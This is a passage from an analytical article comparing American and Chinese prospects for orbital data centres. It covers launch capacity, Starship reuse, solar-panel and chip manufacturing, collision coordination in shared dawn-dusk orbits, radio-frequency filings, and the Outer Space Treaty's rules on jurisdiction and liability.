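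At its long-run average of about 11 tonnes per launch, SpaceX would have put about 1,500 tonnes into orbit in 2026. Chinese rockets would have carried roughly 600 tonnes if they had all been full, but many were not. At SpaceX's target weight for Starmind, 600 tonnes of satellites would provide about 42 megawatts of computing. The satellites for CASC's gigawatt would weigh 24 times as much.

Starship could widen this gap quickly. 东方财富网, a Chinese financial site, cited a launch-tracking service's estimate that Starship's September flight put about 52 tonnes into orbit. CAS Space, China's leading private launch company, put about 9 tonnes into orbit in the first nine months of the year. The Long March 10B can carry 16 tonnes, so launching one gigawatt of Starmind-type satellites would take nearly 900 flights, compared with 143 for a fully loaded Starship.

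### Gracias's argument that Starship is harder to copy

Antonio Gracias, one of SpaceX's earliest investors, thinks the American lead in rockets will last. Five days after the July recovery, he told a defence conference in Pennsylvania that China had needed 11 years to match SpaceX's first booster landing in 2015. "It'll take them a lot longer to copy Starship," he said, according to *China's SpaceX moment?*, a PennLive report (Luciew, 2026). SpaceX first caught a returning ship in November 2026. Counting from then, China will not have an equivalent of Starship until well after 2037 if Gracias is right.

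His figure of 11 years is roughly right for the gap between the two first landings, which was about ten and a half years. It may even understate China's lag, because a landing is useful only if the booster flies again. SpaceX first reused a Falcon 9 booster in March 2017. More than nine and a half years later, China had still not reused a booster.

Physics also supports Gracias's argument. A booster turns back at around 2 kilometres a second, while Starship's upper stage returns from orbit at nearly 8. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so each kilogram of the upper stage has to lose about 15 times as much energy as each kilogram of the booster. The upper stage needs a heat shield that can survive this repeatedly without long repairs, and neither SpaceX nor anyone in China has shown that it has one yet.

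But the 11-year gap between the two landings may overstate how long copying took, because for much of that time China wasn't launching thousands of satellites and had little need for reusable rockets. LandSpace presented its plans for Zhuque-3 in late 2023 and landed a booster less than three years later. China now has a stronger reason to hurry, several companies competing to build the rockets, and SpaceX's public test flights to learn from. Its engineers have also been redesigning Long March 9 to resemble Starship since about 2022.

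Musk is less confident than Gracias that China will stay behind. He told CCTV in September that full and rapid reuse was the central breakthrough for spaceflight and that other countries would eventually master it. He said China certainly could, but gave no date. A lag of five to ten years behind Starship seems more likely than Gracias's "a lot longer" than 11 years, though that depends on whether Long March 9 stays on schedule.

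Gracias said red tape was the only obstacle to an American victory. He also said data centres in space would cut the cost of power to "basically zero". That is true but saves little, because power is a small part of a data centre's cost.

### Cheap panels, heavy satellites

China's greatest advantage in orbit would be manufacturing. Its factories can make more than 1,000 gigawatts of solar panels a year, most of the world's capacity. A hundred gigawatts for satellites would equal less than a tenth of that, although panels for space have to be lighter and withstand radiation. China also makes batteries, power electronics and cars on a huge scale, which takes skills that a satellite factory needs.

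Once launches are cheap, the satellite itself is the main extra cost of computing in orbit. China might be able to build satellites for less than SpaceX, but it would still need a way to launch them. The operators of its two large internet constellations plan about 28,000 satellites in total but have launched only hundreds.

Huawei's weaker chips are a bigger handicap for China in orbit than on the ground, where it can make up for them with spare electricity. In orbit, extra power requires more solar panels and radiators, which rockets have to lift. Judging by Huawei's Horinger site, a Chinese constellation would need at least 50% more power than an American one with H100s to do the same work, and the gap would be wider against Nvidia's newest chips.

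This handicap would shrink if China closed its chip gap by 2029, as Musk forecasts. But China would then have less reason to go to orbit right away, since it could run the new chips on the ground. It could let SpaceX make the expensive early mistakes, then build its own constellation from the designs that worked. Waiting would be risky only if SpaceX grew fast enough to take the best orbits and customers first.

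### Two constellations in the same orbits

Both countries would want dawn-dusk orbits, because they offer almost constant sunlight. SpaceX has permission to use altitudes between 500 and 1,002 kilometres, and the Beijing institute proposed 700 to 800. Those altitudes are mostly empty, but satellites move so fast that even rare close approaches are dangerous.

A satellite can travel round a dawn-dusk orbit in either direction, crossing the equator northwards at dawn and southwards at dusk, or the reverse. If SpaceX and China chose opposite directions at the same height, their satellites would meet almost head-on at about 15 kilometres a second, but they would pass one another much more slowly if both went the same way in nearly matching orbits. An agreement on directions and heights would remove a large part of the danger of collision without limiting how many satellites either country could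 launch.

The number of possible encounters grows faster than the number of satellites. If an American and a Chinese constellation each have N satellites, there are about N²/2 pairs within each constellation and N² pairs with one satellite from each, so about half of all pairs are mixed. SpaceX can coordinate its own satellites by computer, but for the mixed pairs it needs to know where China's satellites are going and whether they are about to move.

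A collision warning is only useful if each operator knows what the other will do, because two satellites that dodge in the same direction can still collide. Chinese and American operators have sometimes lacked that information. In 2021 China complained to the United Nations that its space station had twice moved to avoid Starlink satellites. In December 2025 a SpaceX executive complained that a newly launched Chinese satellite had passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite, and that its operator had not shared its planned path. Coordination has improved somewhat. A NASA official said in 2025 that China's space agency had contacted NASA about a possible collision for the first time and offered to move its own satellite.

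Debris threatens both countries, whoever creates it. CSET (2026), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of Shenzhou-20, a Chinese spacecraft whose crew had to come home in another spacecraft after debris struck theirs in 2025. A collision between two satellites the size of AI1 would scatter fragments through orbits that both constellations use, and above 700 kilometres some of them would stay there for decades or longer.

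When CCTV asked Musk where the United States and China could work together in space, he said the most important thing was to coordinate orbits closely when launching satellites, so that they don't collide. This is compatible with a plan to beat China in orbit, just as airlines compete for passengers while following the same air traffic rules. His answer also suggests that he expects China to have a lot of satellites.

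Satellite operators also have to coordinate their use of radio frequencies. Governments register their operators' plans with the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and an operator that files later generally has to avoid interfering with earlier ones. To keep its rights, an operator must launch its first satellite within seven years and then meet further deadlines. In December 2025 Chinese organisations filed plans for about 200,000 satellites. Filing is cheap and many plans are never carried out, but these filings could give China a claim to frequencies long before it has the rockets to launch the satellites. Lasers ease the shortage of frequencies because they need no radio licence, but each satellite still needs a radio link for control.

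### Who answers for a satellite

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which both countries have joined, would govern both constellations. Article II bars countries from claiming any part of space as their territory. The United States therefore can't legally reserve the dawn-dusk orbits for itself or otherwise exclude China to meet Musk's condition.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space and requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of them. The American government is therefore responsible for Starmind, which SpaceX owns, and the Chinese government is responsible for ADA Space. In the United States, the FCC licenses the radio links and the Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches, but no agency has clear authority over everything a computing satellite does in orbit.

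Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it. An American-registered satellite remains under American law even when it passes over China, so the US government could forbid SpaceX from renting out its chips to Chinese companies, much as it could for a data centre in Texas. China would have the same power over its own satellites. Computers are harder to inspect in orbit, however.

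Under the Outer Space Treaty, the countries that launch a satellite are liable for damage it causes. The later Liability Convention makes them liable for damage on the ground regardless of fault, but after a collision in orbit, the injured country has to prove that the other was at fault. That would be difficult if neither operator had shared its plans. Article IX of the treaty requires countries to respect one another's interests and consult before activities that could cause harmful interference, but it doesn't create a traffic controller or set a rule for which satellite should move.

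In *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk*, a commentary for the American think tank the Brookings Institution, Tokos (2026) urges the United States to improve these arrangements with other countries before it relies on untested data centres in space. The FCC has already approved a million satellites, so SpaceX can begin launching without any such agreement. The risk is small while Starmind has a few hundred satellites. Agreeing on directions and heights then would be far easier than after the United States and China had filled the same orbits.
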